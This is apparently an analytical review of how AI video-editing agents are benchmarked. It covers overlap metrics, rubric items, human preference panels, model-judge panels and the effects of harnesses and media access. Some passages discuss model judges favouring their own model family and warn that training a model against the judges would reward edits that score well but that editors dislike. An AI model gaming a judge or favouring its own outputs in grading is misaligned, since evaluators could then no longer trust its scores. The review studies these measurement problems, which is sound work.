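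CutVerse ties agents to a particular way of using the program. Its milestones come from one professional's recording, and some questions describe that person's actions rather than the result. One question is whether the agent clicked the blue Export button. Another is whether it shortened a clip by dragging the right edge, with a label above the timeline showing the new length. An agent that cut the clip and deleted the end would produce the same timeline but might fail the question. Agreement between the judge and the professionals doesn't rule out this problem, since both could be answering the same narrow question.

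Working by mouse and keyboard restricts an agent, and Gupta and colleagues compared it directly with writing code. Its one practical advantage is that an agent that can use Premiere Pro can take over an editor's existing project. FrontierVideo's method can't be applied to such a project without new software to read the project's objects. The method also needs a working reference project for every task, which the team expects to remain the largest cost of extending it to other fields.

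None of these checks measures whether a video is worth watching. The FrontierVideo team plans to have people rate the rhythm, style and visual coherence of whole films, but those ratings won't count toward the benchmark's score.

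## Judging the quality of an edit when many edits are valid

Benchmark builders have tried four ways to judge an edit when many versions could be good. They compare the agent's cuts with those of professionals, break quality down into yes-or-no questions, ask people which of two versions they prefer, or adjust AI models' scores to match people's preferences.

### Overlap with professional cuts

If professionals with the same footage and the same purpose tend to keep the same moments, a good agent should keep many of those moments too. Ogata and colleagues built MEDit-Bench on this idea. They took 60 videos, averaging just under 14 minutes, and wrote three messages for each, such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". Three professional editors independently cut each video to fit each message, which produced 540 edits. The editors could only select and reorder stretches of the source. They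 ignored the sound and wrote a reason for every cut.

The message made a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.42 between two editors with the same message, but was only 0.15 between one editor's cuts for two different messages.

The benchmark scores a model by comparing its list of cuts with each professional's list. Suppose a professional keeps three 40-second stretches, starting at 60, 300 and 540 seconds. A model also keeps three 40-second stretches, starting at 60, 320 and 720 seconds. The two edits share 60 seconds of footage and together cover 180 seconds, so their overlap is 60/180 = 0.33. The three measures use this overlap in different ways:

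- mIoU (mean intersection over union) is the average overlap across all comparisons.
- R@θ is the share of comparisons in which the overlap reaches a threshold θ. The model in the example succeeds at R@0.3 and fails at R@0.5.
- F1@θ works cut by cut. It pairs each of the model's cuts with at most one of the professional's, and a pair counts if its own overlap is at least θ. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the model's cuts that have a match, and the professional's cuts that have one. At a threshold of 0.3, two of the three cuts match and F1 is 0.67. At 0.5, only the first matches and F1 is 0.33.

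These are some of the results from July 2026:

| Editor | R@0.3 | R@0.5 | R@0.7 | F1@0.3 | F1@0.7 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional | 0.432 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.277 | 0.109 | 0.290 |
| GPT-5 | 0.348 | 0.065 | 0.009 | 0.273 | 0.064 | 0.253 |
| MEDitor-8B | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.258 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.263 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.255 | 0.083 | 0.235 |
| Random cuts | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.112 |

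When two professionals worked from the same footage and the same message, their edits overlapped by half or more in only 13% of comparisons. A model's edit that overlaps little with a professional's may therefore be bad or just different. Edits by GPT-5, a model from 2025, overlapped with a professional's almost as much as another professional's did. This doesn't show that they were almost as good, because the measures count all footage outside the professional's selection as equally wrong, whether it is a sensible alternative or an irrelevant shot.

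A model can also raise its overlap without learning to edit. Ogata and colleagues trained MEDitor-8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, with rewards for overlap and for matching individual cuts. When they trained a smaller version on overlap alone, it kept an average of 1.8 long stretches per video, compared with 11.5 stretches for the professionals. Its mIoU was still 0.240, almost the same as the 0.247 it reached with both rewards. The difference showed up in F1@0.5, which was 0.06 with the overlap reward alone and 0.15 with both.

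None of the three measures depends on the order of the cuts. Professional editors moved at least one shot out of its original order in about 26% of their edits, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never did. A model that matched a professional's selection exactly could get full marks even if its edit told the story in the wrong order.

Overlap was also lower for vaguer messages, averaging about 34% less for the most ambiguous than for the least ambiguous. Ogata and colleagues treat ambiguity as a source of difficulty, and it may be one, but a vague message also allows more good edits, so we would expect lower overlap even from an excellent editor. They don't report whether the professionals overlapped less with one another on those messages, which would help to separate the two explanations.

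Viewers recruited from a crowdsourcing platform compared a professional edit with Gemini 3 Pro's edit of the same video and preferred the professional edit 56.7% of the time. The two edits' ratings differed most for the order of the cuts and how well the edit conveyed the message. In the white rabbit video, the professional showed the bullying before the revenge, while Gemini went straight to the revenge. Viewers rated the order of the cuts 4.33 out of 5 for the professional and 1.67 for Gemini, even though they found Gemini's transitions smoother.

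Ogata and colleagues describe the overall gap as large, but 57 to 43 is a modest majority. Three viewers judged each of the 90 pairs of videos, which gives 270 first choices and a margin of error of about six points. The professional edit was also always Video A, so any habit of favoring the first video would have raised its share.

### A model judge that favored the first video

Ogata and colleagues showed a Gemini model two edits, one of them professional, and asked it which conveyed the message better. Its choice depended heavily on the order of the edits. It chose the professional edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first, and 20.2% of the time when it came second.

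Averaging the results from both orders cancels this bias, but the judge then preferred Gemini 3 Pro's edits to the professionals' 62.1% of the time, while people preferred the professionals'. Although the judge gave the same answer in 83 to 87% of repeated trials, its choices matched people's in 59.9% of cases, and a coin toss would match in 50%. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18.

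The judge may also have favored edits from its own model family. The paper names three different Gemini models as the judge, so it is hard to tell how closely the judge was related to the models that made the edits.

The published win rates are also inconsistent. In the main table, Gemini 3 Pro has a win rate of 72.8%, with a win counted only if the judge prefers the model's edit in both orders. But the judge chose Gemini's edit 44.4% of the time when it came second, so the rate of wins in both orders can't exceed 44.4%. According to the supplement, the main paper reports the 62.1% average instead. Ogata and colleagues themselves call the judge unreliable for this task, and the win rates are best ignored.

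### Turning "good pacing" into yes-or-no questions

Experts who disagree about whether an edit is good may still agree on whether the main character appears in the first ten seconds. Cao and colleagues relied on this for Repurpose, the open-ended family in AgenticVBench. Its 36 tasks have 1,069 yes-or-no questions, or rubric items, in five groups:

- Format covers the hard delivery requirements, which code checks.
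- Visual covers whether the required scenes survive, whether color and lighting are continuous, and whether transitions are easy to follow.
- Narrative covers the story arc, its key moments, its turns and its reveals.
- Sound covers audio quality, a consistent voice, synchronization and the development of the soundtrack.
- Penalty items, which are optional, deduct points for faults that make a video hard to follow or take it outside the brief.

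Before writing any tasks, the experts practiced rewriting broad criteria such as "good pacing" and "strong story arc" as checks someone could make from the source video, the brief and the submitted files. For each real task, they listed what they would look for in a normal review, then worked with the research team to split it into separate items. Each item had to follow from the brief, be observable in the files, have a yes-or-no answer and not depend on anything only its author knew.

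For the recap of *KNEAD*, "good pacing" could become "Does the alien take over before the 40-second mark?" and "Does the title stay up long enough to read?" Two graders would probably give the same answers. But a recap could pass both checks and still drag, because pacing also depends on how long each shot feels compared with the shots around it.

The reported agreement is 96.9% for Visual items, 96.4% for Narrative and 98.2% for Sound. The paper presents these figures as agreement between experts, but it also says they were measured after the team tuned a model grader to match human answers, so they could instead describe agreement between people and the model.

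The agreement figures also depend on which items remained, because Cao and colleagues revised, split or removed items with low agreement, and they don't report how many. Chance can also produce high percentages. If two graders each answered yes to 95% of questions at random, they would agree about 90% of the time. This matters most for videos that pass nearly every item, like those of the film students, who scored 95%. Chance would produce much less agreement on a video that passed 30% of its items, so the graders probably did agree substantially more than chance would predict. The paper doesn't report a kappa, which would measure how much more.

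Some low-agreement items were probably badly worded, and rewriting them improved the benchmark. Others may have divided graders because competent editors differ about, for example, whether a reveal comes too early. Removing those items makes the scores more repeatable but leaves out some of the judgment that clients pay for. The *KNEAD* recap made without looking at the film scored high, so some of the remaining items evidently don't require much understanding of the footage.

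In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also tried a separate rubric for each project. They found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to asking people to judge the work as a whole.

### Whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects of many kinds, including video, animation and audio. Each has the original brief, the input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. Evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and give it one of three grades:

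1. It is worse than the professional's, to the point that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and a client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall.

Three evaluators grade each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. The scale has no obvious place for work that is slightly worse than the professional's but still acceptable, which must be common in editing.

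Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the new record to Claude Fable 5, which attempted only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to it. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would be 14.6%. These rates combine all project types, so they don't show how often a client would accept an agent's video. Some of the failures in 2025 were basic, such as an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

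Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable, but nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the 94.4% figure is almost no evidence that the evaluators could recognize acceptable work. When evaluators compared two agents' deliverables, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers expect agreement on acceptability to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

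*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of human professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert judges the model's work to be as good as the professional's or better. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other had a preference.

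Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They judged it better than the human's in 23% of ratings, and bad or worse in about 29%. The win-or-tie rate can therefore be well below the share of work that a client could use.

Recent figures for media work are sparse. *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) reports that the model GLM 5.2 won or tied on two of five tasks (40%) for audio and video technicians. Five tasks are too few to support any conclusion about editing.

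Both benchmarks also leave out much of an editor's contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. An editor normally gets notes on a first version and revises it.

### How 43 editors compared 863 pairs of videos

Gupta and colleagues used the win-or-tie rate only for video editing. They paid 43 freelance video editors by the hour to compare agents' edits with the human reference edits in Timeline-Bench. Three editors judged each of the 863 videos that agents delivered.

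The comparison page labeled the two edits A and B in random order and kept the answer buttons locked until both had played to the end at normal speed with sound. It then asked, "Considering the complete viewing experience, which version would you choose for this project?" The editors could choose either version, say they had no meaningful preference, or mark the pair as impossible to assess. The comparisons produced 2,582 usable judgments.

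The order of the videos made little difference to the editors. They preferred the agent's version 10.5% of the time when it came first and 11.7% when it came second, a gap that chance could easily explain. In MEDit-Bench, the Gemini judge's preferences changed by 35 points depending on the order.

The editors saw one line about the audience and purpose but not the brief. This kept their preferences separate from compliance with the brief, which Timeline-Bench tests in other ways. It also meant that an editor could choose a version because of something the client had ruled out. Of the 43 editors, 31 reported three years of professional experience or less.

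Overall, the judges preferred the reference edit in 83.5% of judgments and the agent's in 11.1%, and had no preference in the rest. An agent as good as the people who made the reference edits would win about half the comparisons, so its win-or-tie rate would be slightly above 50%, not 100%.

### Three model judges and a margin

Hiring editors to judge every new agent would be slow and expensive, so Gupta and colleagues built a quality test that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges instead. Each model scores an edit without seeing the other version, so it can't favor whichever one is shown first.

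The judges get the same line about audience and purpose that the editors saw, along with written guidance on what makes an edit acceptable. Gemini watches the video with sound and scores it twice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude get contact sheets with one frame per second, plus four measurements: cuts per minute, the longest stretch of static picture, the loudness and the share of silence. Because these two judges never hear the edit, they can't tell whether the music suits the story or whether a cut lands on the beat.

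A judge gives an overall grade from 1 to 10, and grades for story, pacing, picture, sound and graphics. The judge's score for the edit is the overall grade plus a fifth of the average of the other five grades. If the overall grade is 7 and the others also average 7, the score is 7 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.4.

Some judges are more generous than others, so the test converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that judge's average for all 919 videos in the study. The panel score is the average of the three z-scores. Here is a calculation with made-up scores:

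| Judge | Judge's average | Standard deviation | Agent's edit | Reference edit | Agent's z-score | Reference z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.0 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.2 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The agent's panel score is 1.00 and the reference edit's is 0.57, so the agent is ahead by 0.43. Whether that is enough depends on where the task comes from, because each collection has its own tie margin that the agent's lead has to reach:

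| Collection | Tie margin | Result with a lead of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| EditStock | 0.21 | Pass |
| Cinestudy | 0.30 | Pass |
| Commercial | 0.52 | Fail |
| UGC | 1.54 | Fail |

Gupta and colleagues set the margins using the editors' votes. For each collection, they calculated the share of votes that favored the agent's edit or found no difference. They then chose the margin that brought the share of agents' edits passing the test as close as possible to that figure without exceeding it. In UGC, the collection of short vertical videos, agents won or tied in about 7% of judgments, so only about 7% of their edits, those with the largest leads, pass.

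All four margins are above zero because the judges rated agents' edits more favorably than the editors did. The difference is especially large in UGC, where an agent's edit must score roughly 1.5 to 2.3 points higher than the professional's on a 10-point scale to count as equally good. The margin corrects how many edits pass but not which ones, because that depends on the judges' ranking.

### How a test can rank agents well and judge single edits badly

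Timeline-Bench's main score is the resolution rate, the share of tasks on which an agent's edit passes every test, including the quality test. Across the 16 agents, the resolution rate has a correlation of 0.93 with the editors' win-or-tie rate, and the two differ by three percentage points on average. On single edits, however, the panel's agreement with the majority of the editors is only κ = 0.15.

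Both results can be true because the editors and the panel can approve the same number of edits without approving the same ones. Suppose an agent makes 56 edits, and the editors and the panel each approve 12 of them, or 21%, but only four edits are approved by both. They then agree about 40 of the 56 edits (four that both accept and 36 that both reject), or 71%. With approval rates this low, chance alone would produce 66% agreement, so κ is (0.71 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.15. If the same thing happens with every agent, the panel will rank the agents correctly while being wrong about many of their edits.

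A single editor did no better than the panel, agreeing with the majority of the other editors at κ = 0.14, so using the panel is about as good as adding one more person. That is a reasonable standard for a substitute, but the low agreement also shows that one person's opinion reveals little about an edit. Questions of fact are much easier to judge. In CutVerse, a model judge and professionals agreed at least 98% of the time about what the screen showed.

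The panel also only weakly predicts which tasks agents can do. Across the 56 tasks, the share of agents that passed the quality test had a correlation of only 0.32 with the editors' win-or-tie rate.

### From noisy votes to a reliability of 0.84

The editors often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.10 for their votes. Yet Gupta and colleagues estimate the reliability of the agents' win-or-tie rates at 0.84.

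Averaging explains most of the difference. An agent's rate is based on about 168 votes, three for each of 56 tasks. If the true rate is 20% and the votes are independent, the typical error is 40 percentage points for a single vote but about three for the average of 168. The agents' rates range from 4.0% to 24.4%, so a three-point error is small enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but too large to tell the strong ones apart.

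The estimate of 0.84 comes from splitting the votes. Gupta and colleagues randomly picked one of the three votes for each pair of videos and calculated every agent's rate from those votes, then calculated a second set of rates from the remaining two votes. Over 3,000 random splits, the correlation between the two sets averaged 0.70.

Let p be the reliability of the rates based on one vote, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between agents. The rest, 1 − p, is noise. Averaging two votes halves the noise, so the total variation in the second set is p + (1 − p)/2, which equals (1 + p)/2. The two sets have only the real differences in common, so the expected correlation between them is:

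p / √((1 + p)/2) = 0.70

Solving this gives p = 0.63. With three votes, the noise falls to a third:

reliability = p / (p + (1 − p)/3) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12) = 0.84

If three other editors judged each video, the new rates should correlate at about 0.84 with the old ones. This figure doesn't account for variation between runs or in the choice of tasks, because both sets of rates use the same videos.

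The same formula shows that judging a single edit reliably takes many votes. If α = 0.10 is roughly the reliability of one vote about one edit, three votes have a reliability of only 0.25, and reaching 0.8 would take about 36 editors per edit.

Because the votes are noisy, with a reliability of 0.84, even a perfect measure of the agents' true rates would be expected to correlate with them at only about √0.84, or 0.92. The test's correlation of 0.93 is therefore about as high as it could be expected to reach, and with just 16 agents, a little of its success is probably luck.

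### Judges that are also contestants

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are judges in Timeline-Bench and also power five of the 16 agents between them. Seven more agents use other models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies that make the judges. This is a concern because models often prefer their own work. In GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), a grader built from GPT-5 agreed with human experts 66% of the time overall, but it did worse on the output of OpenAI's own strong models.

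Gupta and colleagues don't report a test for self-preference, but their published rates allow a rough check, since a favored agent should do better with the panel than with the editors. Resolution rates averaged 1.6 points below win-or-tie rates for the five agents that use a judge's model, and 2.9 points below for the other 11. Self-preference would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is less than one task per agent, and the resolution rate also depends on tests that don't involve the panel.

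Using judges from three companies limits the effect of a model favoring its own edits. If GPT-6 Astra raised the scores of its own edits by 0.3 standard deviations, their panel scores would rise by only 0.1. Even that could matter near the top of the ranking, where the two best agents are less than four percentage points apart. Gupta and colleagues calculate that lowering every margin by 0.1 would add 27 resolved runs out of 896, or about three percentage points.

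A separate problem is that Gupta and colleagues fitted the margins to the votes of the same editors they used to check the test. To avoid scoring an agent with margins based on votes on its own edits, they recalculated the margins for each agent using only the votes on the other 15 agents. The results barely changed, and no margin moved by more than 0.09. This guards well against circularity for any one agent, but it can't show whether the margins would suit other editors or tasks, since all the votes come from the same 43 people and 56 assignments.

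The calibration could also be less accurate for new agents. The published margins correct for how much the judges overrated the agents of September 2026. An agent with a different style, perhaps one whose edits look excellent in still frames but have poor rhythm, might need a larger correction. Detecting this would require new votes from editors.

The test is therefore suitable for sorting agents into stronger and weaker groups, provided they resemble the ones it was calibrated on, but not for choosing the best of several edits for a client. In the example with 56 edits, the editors had rejected eight of the 12 that passed.

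Using the test to reward a model during training would be worse. The model would earn most of its rewards for edits that editors don't like, and over many rounds it would learn to make edits that the judges score highly. The judges already overrate agents' UGC edits by a wide margin. Timeline-Bench's access terms forbid training or tuning on the benchmark.

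## How the harness and its senses change the result

In Timeline-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the video with sound when it judges an edit. When it competes as an agent, it works mainly from still frames and transcripts, as the other models do, because it can only use what its harness passes to it.

Three benchmarks have kept the model fixed and changed the harness or its tools. In MMTB and AgenticVBench, some of these changes made a large difference. In Timeline-Bench, switching between coding harnesses made no clear difference, but removing the command line did.

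### Three ways to take in footage

With native input, the model receives the recording itself. According to Google's *Video understanding*, Gemini models accept video files directly and can refer to specific timestamps. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reports that the standard mode samples one frame per second unless the user changes the rate. At that rate, the model misses 23 of every 24 frames in a film that runs at 24 frames per second. It can miss a very short shot entirely, and it can't tell exactly where a cut is.

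A newer mode lets the model choose which parts of the timeline to load, and whether to load them as frames, sound or transcript. *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, lists it under September 1 for three of the smaller Gemini models. MMTB's runs took place four months earlier, so its results don't reflect this mode.

Giving a model the audio itself preserves much that a transcript loses. Google's *Audio understanding* lists detecting emotion in speech and music among Gemini's uses. But according to Google's 2025 guide *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, Gemini mixes all the channels of a recording into one. A model that processes audio this way can't detect that the dialogue plays only from the left speaker.

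With still frames, the agent can extract every frame around a cut or enlarge one corner of the picture, so frames can be more precise than native video. But frames have no sound, and the agent has to work out movement by comparing them. Contact sheets cover more time but shrink each picture. In the Formula 1 repair, the contact sheet showed nothing wrong, and the agent confirmed the fault only by enlarging the leaderboard.

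The agent also has to open the frames it extracts. In the run that made a recap of *KNEAD* without looking at the film, Cao and colleagues found that the agent had extracted two sets of frames. But it only listed the folders, and Gemini CLI shows the model an image only when the agent reads the file.

The third way is to convert picture and sound into text or numbers. Speech recognition produces words with timestamps, OCR (optical character recognition) reads text on the screen, and meters measure loudness, silence or pitch. The results are exact and easy to search, so a program can find every silence longer than two seconds in an hour of interviews. But a transcript doesn't record tone of voice, and a peak in loudness could be laughter or a slammed door.

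Gupta and colleagues found that in up to 55 of 56 runs, GPT agents in Codex printed excerpts of sound as base64, which writes a file's raw data as letters and digits. This conversion almost certainly doesn't let a language model hear the sound.

### One model with different senses

Heo and colleagues ran MMTB's 105 media-file tasks with several versions of a harness called Terminus. Every version let the agent run commands, so it could always use ffmpeg, speech recognition and OCR. The versions differed in whether the agent could also view images, listen to audio or watch video directly. Each agent had ten minutes and one attempt per task.

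These are the results from May 2026:

| Direct access to | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tasks solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro: average score | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.4% | 16.2% | 6.7% |
| Images | 10.5% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Audio | 25.7% | 34.9% | 10.5% |
| Video | 28.6% | 39.5% | 22.9% |
| Audio and video | 27.6% | 40.8% | 21.9% |
| Images and audio | 33.3% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
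| Images and video | 33.3% | 43.2% | 16.2% |
| All three, always offered | 32.4% | 42.6% | 17.1% |
| All three, with unneeded tools hidden | 37.1% | 46.9% | 22.9% |

Direct access to audio or video raised the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved from 13 to 27 or 30. Images alone didn't help, but the image-only version used a differently written prompt, so that comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

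The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Heo and colleagues describe images as a useful complement to audio or video, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks when it also had images. But Gemini 2.5 Flash solved fewer tasks with images and video than with video alone. Adding audio to video didn't help either model, possibly because the video tool already gave them the soundtrack, which video files usually include.

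Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the best result, 39 tasks solved (37.1%), when the harness had all three tools but hid those that didn't match the files in the workspace. For example, the harness removed the listening tool if there was no separate sound file, even if a video had sound. When the harness always offered all three tools, the model solved 34 tasks, one fewer than with the image tool and either one of the others.

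Hiding a tool can help because agents waste time on it. Two failures described earlier came from the version that always offered every tool: the agent that never wrote `mismatches.json`, and the one whose subtitles were 0.7 seconds off. Both agents had watched the video, then extracted audio clips from it and listened to them. With the listening tool hidden, the first task's score rose from 0 to 0.60 and the second's from 0.64 to 0.96. Heo and colleagues chose these runs to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. Hiding tools added five solved tasks for one model and six for the other, but with only one attempt per task, this is suggestive, not conclusive.

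Direct access also doesn't guarantee understanding. In one task, agents had to choose between musical takes. The text-only agent read the brief and guessed a filename, the agent with images plotted each take's pitch, and the agents with audio listened to every take. But with all three senses, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only two of the 11 tasks that involved understanding music.

### The cost of working around a missing sense

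Heo and colleagues measured the cost of converting media with command-line tools by comparing runs on tasks that both the full harness and a restricted one had solved. They included only tasks that required a sense the restricted harness lacked and in which its agent had used command-line tools instead. On average, the restricted agents cost 1.6 to 7.7 times as much as the full one. In the worst case, an agent that had images and video but no direct access to audio cost 42 times as much.

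Each average covers only four to 14 tasks, so a single task can dominate it. The text-only agent cost 4.1 times as much on average over seven tasks, but one of them cost 26 times as much. If the average is a simple mean of the seven ratios, the workaround cost only about 0.4 times as much as direct access on average across the other six. This makes sense because reading a transcript takes far less computing than watching a video. Workarounds seem to save money unless the agent has to keep trying, which can make them very expensive.

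The comparison also leaves out the cost of workarounds that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total cost divided by the number of tasks it solved is about $3.30 with the full harness, $6.20 with text only and $19.70 with images. These figures use list prices without the usual discount for repeated input, so real bills would be lower.

### Which tasks need ears and eyes

Heo and colleagues also compared the full harness running Gemini 3.1 Pro with Codex running GPT-5.2, which could view images but not hear or watch anything directly. The two agents solved different tasks:

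| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Only the full harness | 28 |
| Only Codex | 6 |
| Both | 11 |
| Neither | 60 |

The 28 tasks include choosing a take by how the line is spoken, finding where an audience member's phone rings, and matching a screen reader's speech to the item highlighted on the screen. These tasks require judging how something sounds or linking a sound to a picture.

The six tasks that only Codex solved include reducing a constant hum, correcting swapped stereo channels and fixing sound that is out of sync with the picture. Measurement works well for all three. Gemini's documented audio limits may also explain the stereo result, because a model that receives one mixed channel can't detect which side a sound comes from. That explanation is an inference from Google's guide, and Heo and colleagues didn't test it.

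The comparison can't show how much native input contributed, because the agents differed in model as well as harness. The harness alone made some difference, since GPT-5.2 solved 17 tasks in Codex and 12 in the image-only version of Terminus, although it could view images in both. Codex cost over four times as much per task at list prices.

The gap was also much smaller in media production, the category closest to editing. The full harness solved 39 tasks across the whole benchmark and Codex solved 17, but on the 40 media production tasks the totals were 12 and nine. Most of the harness's advantage came from tasks such as documenting meetings and giving feedback on performances, so the overall figures are a poor estimate of how much native input would help an editor.

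The ten-minute limit probably hurt Codex more than the full harness. In 39% of its failures, Codex ran out of time while setting up or running tools. With the full harness, the agent more often had the evidence but misinterpreted it, which happened in 47% of failures. A longer limit might therefore narrow the gap, but Heo and colleagues didn't test one.

### GPT-5.5 in three harnesses

In AgenticVBench, Cao and colleagues ran each model in OpenCode and OpenClaw, and in its developer's own harness if there was one. On Assembly, where agents choose clips for a storyboard, GPT-5.5 scored 38 in Codex, 37 in OpenCode and 18 in OpenClaw.

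Under the scoring formula, these correspond to about 59%, 58% and 45% of slots filled correctly, if we ignore failed runs. Of the family's 72 slots, the agent filled nine or ten fewer correctly in OpenClaw than in the other two harnesses.

The proposed cause is that OpenClaw sends images to a second model and passes only that model's description to GPT-5.5, which never receives the images themselves. This is plausible because the wrong clips in Assembly differ from the right one in a single visual property. If the second model describes all three clips as "a woman at a window", GPT-5.5 has no basis for choosing between them. Confirming this explanation would require running OpenClaw with the second model switched off, and Cao and colleagues report no such test.

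They also suggest that this arrangement helped on Sequencing, where GPT-5.5 did best in OpenClaw, because it left the main model free to work on the story. This explanation is more speculative, since OpenClaw led Codex by only three points.

The paper attributes Codex's success to alternating reasoning with actions. On Assembly, this can explain one point at most, because OpenCode did almost as well. The paper also credits the planning tools in Claude Code and the reuse of stored input in OpenCode, and blames Gemini CLI's lack of planning features for Gemini 3 Flash's low Sequencing score. These explanations are based on how the harnesses work and what agents did in them, not on experiments that changed one feature at a time.

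On Assembly, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 0.073 out of 1 in OpenClaw, about eight times its score of 0.009 in OpenCode. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to an incompatibility between OpenCode and the model, but say they don't have the Assembly logs to identify it.

The ratio exaggerates the difference because both scores are close to zero, about the level of random guessing. Measured in slots, the figures are about 38% and 34%, a difference of three slots out of 72. Failed runs also count as zero, so OpenCode may simply have produced more runs without a usable file. The result may mean that one combination was broken, but it is weak evidence of how well Qwen3-VL could choose clips in either harness.

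### Matched pairs in Timeline-Bench

Gupta and colleagues tested four models both in OpenCode and in their developers' own harnesses. They also tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex with editing advice, and with control of a screen instead of a command line. The table shows the differences in the human editors' win-or-tie rate between these agents on the same tasks.

| Change | Difference in points (95% interval) | Tasks resolved, before and after |
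|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: OpenCode to Codex | −4.2 (−13.2 to 4.7) | 10, 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra: OpenCode to Codex | 0.9 (−7.5 to 9.4) | 12, 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1: OpenCode to Claude Code | 0.6 (−9.6 to 10.8) | 10, 10 |
| Claude Opus 5: OpenCode to Claude Code | 5.9 (−2.9 to 14.7) | 10, 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex: editing advice added | 0.6 (−8.4 to 9.6) | 12, 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex: code to screen control | −16.4 (−24.0 to −8.7) | 12, 2 |

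Switching harnesses made no statistically significant difference for any of the four models, and the differences weren't consistently in one direction. Together, the models resolved 42 tasks in OpenCode and 40 in their developers' harnesses. But the confidence intervals are wide, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a change of eight points, which would matter a great deal for a model that wins or ties about 20% of the time.

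The advice was 1,909 words on how to read the brief and footage, plan and build the edit, review it, and use the installed tools. It contained no answers to specific tasks. The agent that received it has the benchmark's highest resolution rate, 26.8%, but its lead of three tasks over the same agent without advice could easily be chance. Human editors rated the two versions almost equally.

The advice may have added little to what GPT-6 Astra had already learned. It also couldn't give the agent new senses. For example, an instruction to cut on the rhythm of the music is hard to follow without hearing it. Both explanations are inferences, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

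### Why screen control did so badly

The screen-control agent edited in the free version of DaVinci Resolve. The project was already open, with all the media imported. The agent could see the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, but it had no command line.

The agent resolved two tasks, while the same model resolved 12 when writing code. Its median run took 53 minutes instead of 20, and it cost about $42 per run instead of $9. These results fit the trouble agents had with timelines and small icons in CutVerse.

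But clicking and dragging can't be the only problem, because this agent also worked without sound. It had no command line, so it couldn't run speech recognition or measure sound levels. Its edits lacked 41.5% of the spoken lines that the briefs required, compared with 5.9% for the agents that wrote code. When human editors rejected its edits, they reported leftover slates (the boards that identify a take), retakes or crew talk, such as someone calling "Action!", 18.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the six best-rated agents.

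The agent that controlled DaVinci Resolve through the screen couldn't hear the footage, as a person can, and this was a severe handicap. The same agent might do much better with a transcript. Timeline-Bench didn't test that, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the program's controls and how much from the missing sound.

### Do the benchmarks really disagree about harnesses?

Cao and colleagues call the harness a first-order factor in performance, while Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between coding harnesses. Much of the conflict disappears when we compare the same harnesses. Timeline-Bench compares OpenCode with Codex and Claude Code. It didn't test OpenClaw, the only harness with which AgenticVBench shows a large gap for GPT-5.5. The Assembly scores for Codex and OpenCode differ by one point.

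Several other differences between the benchmarks may contribute, though no experiment has isolated any of them:

- **Sample size.** Assembly has only 18 tasks, with three runs each, and Cao and colleagues report no interval for the gap. A rough calculation that treats the 72 slots as independent puts the standard error between five and eight percentage points, for a gap of about 13 in the share of slots filled. The gap is also the largest they highlight among many comparisons, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate.
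- **Task type.** Assembly asks agents to notice small visual differences, so a harness that hides the pictures should do badly. Timeline-Bench scores a whole edit, and most unresolved runs fail only its quality test. If all the harnesses leave agents equally unable to judge rhythm or music, switching between them won't help much.
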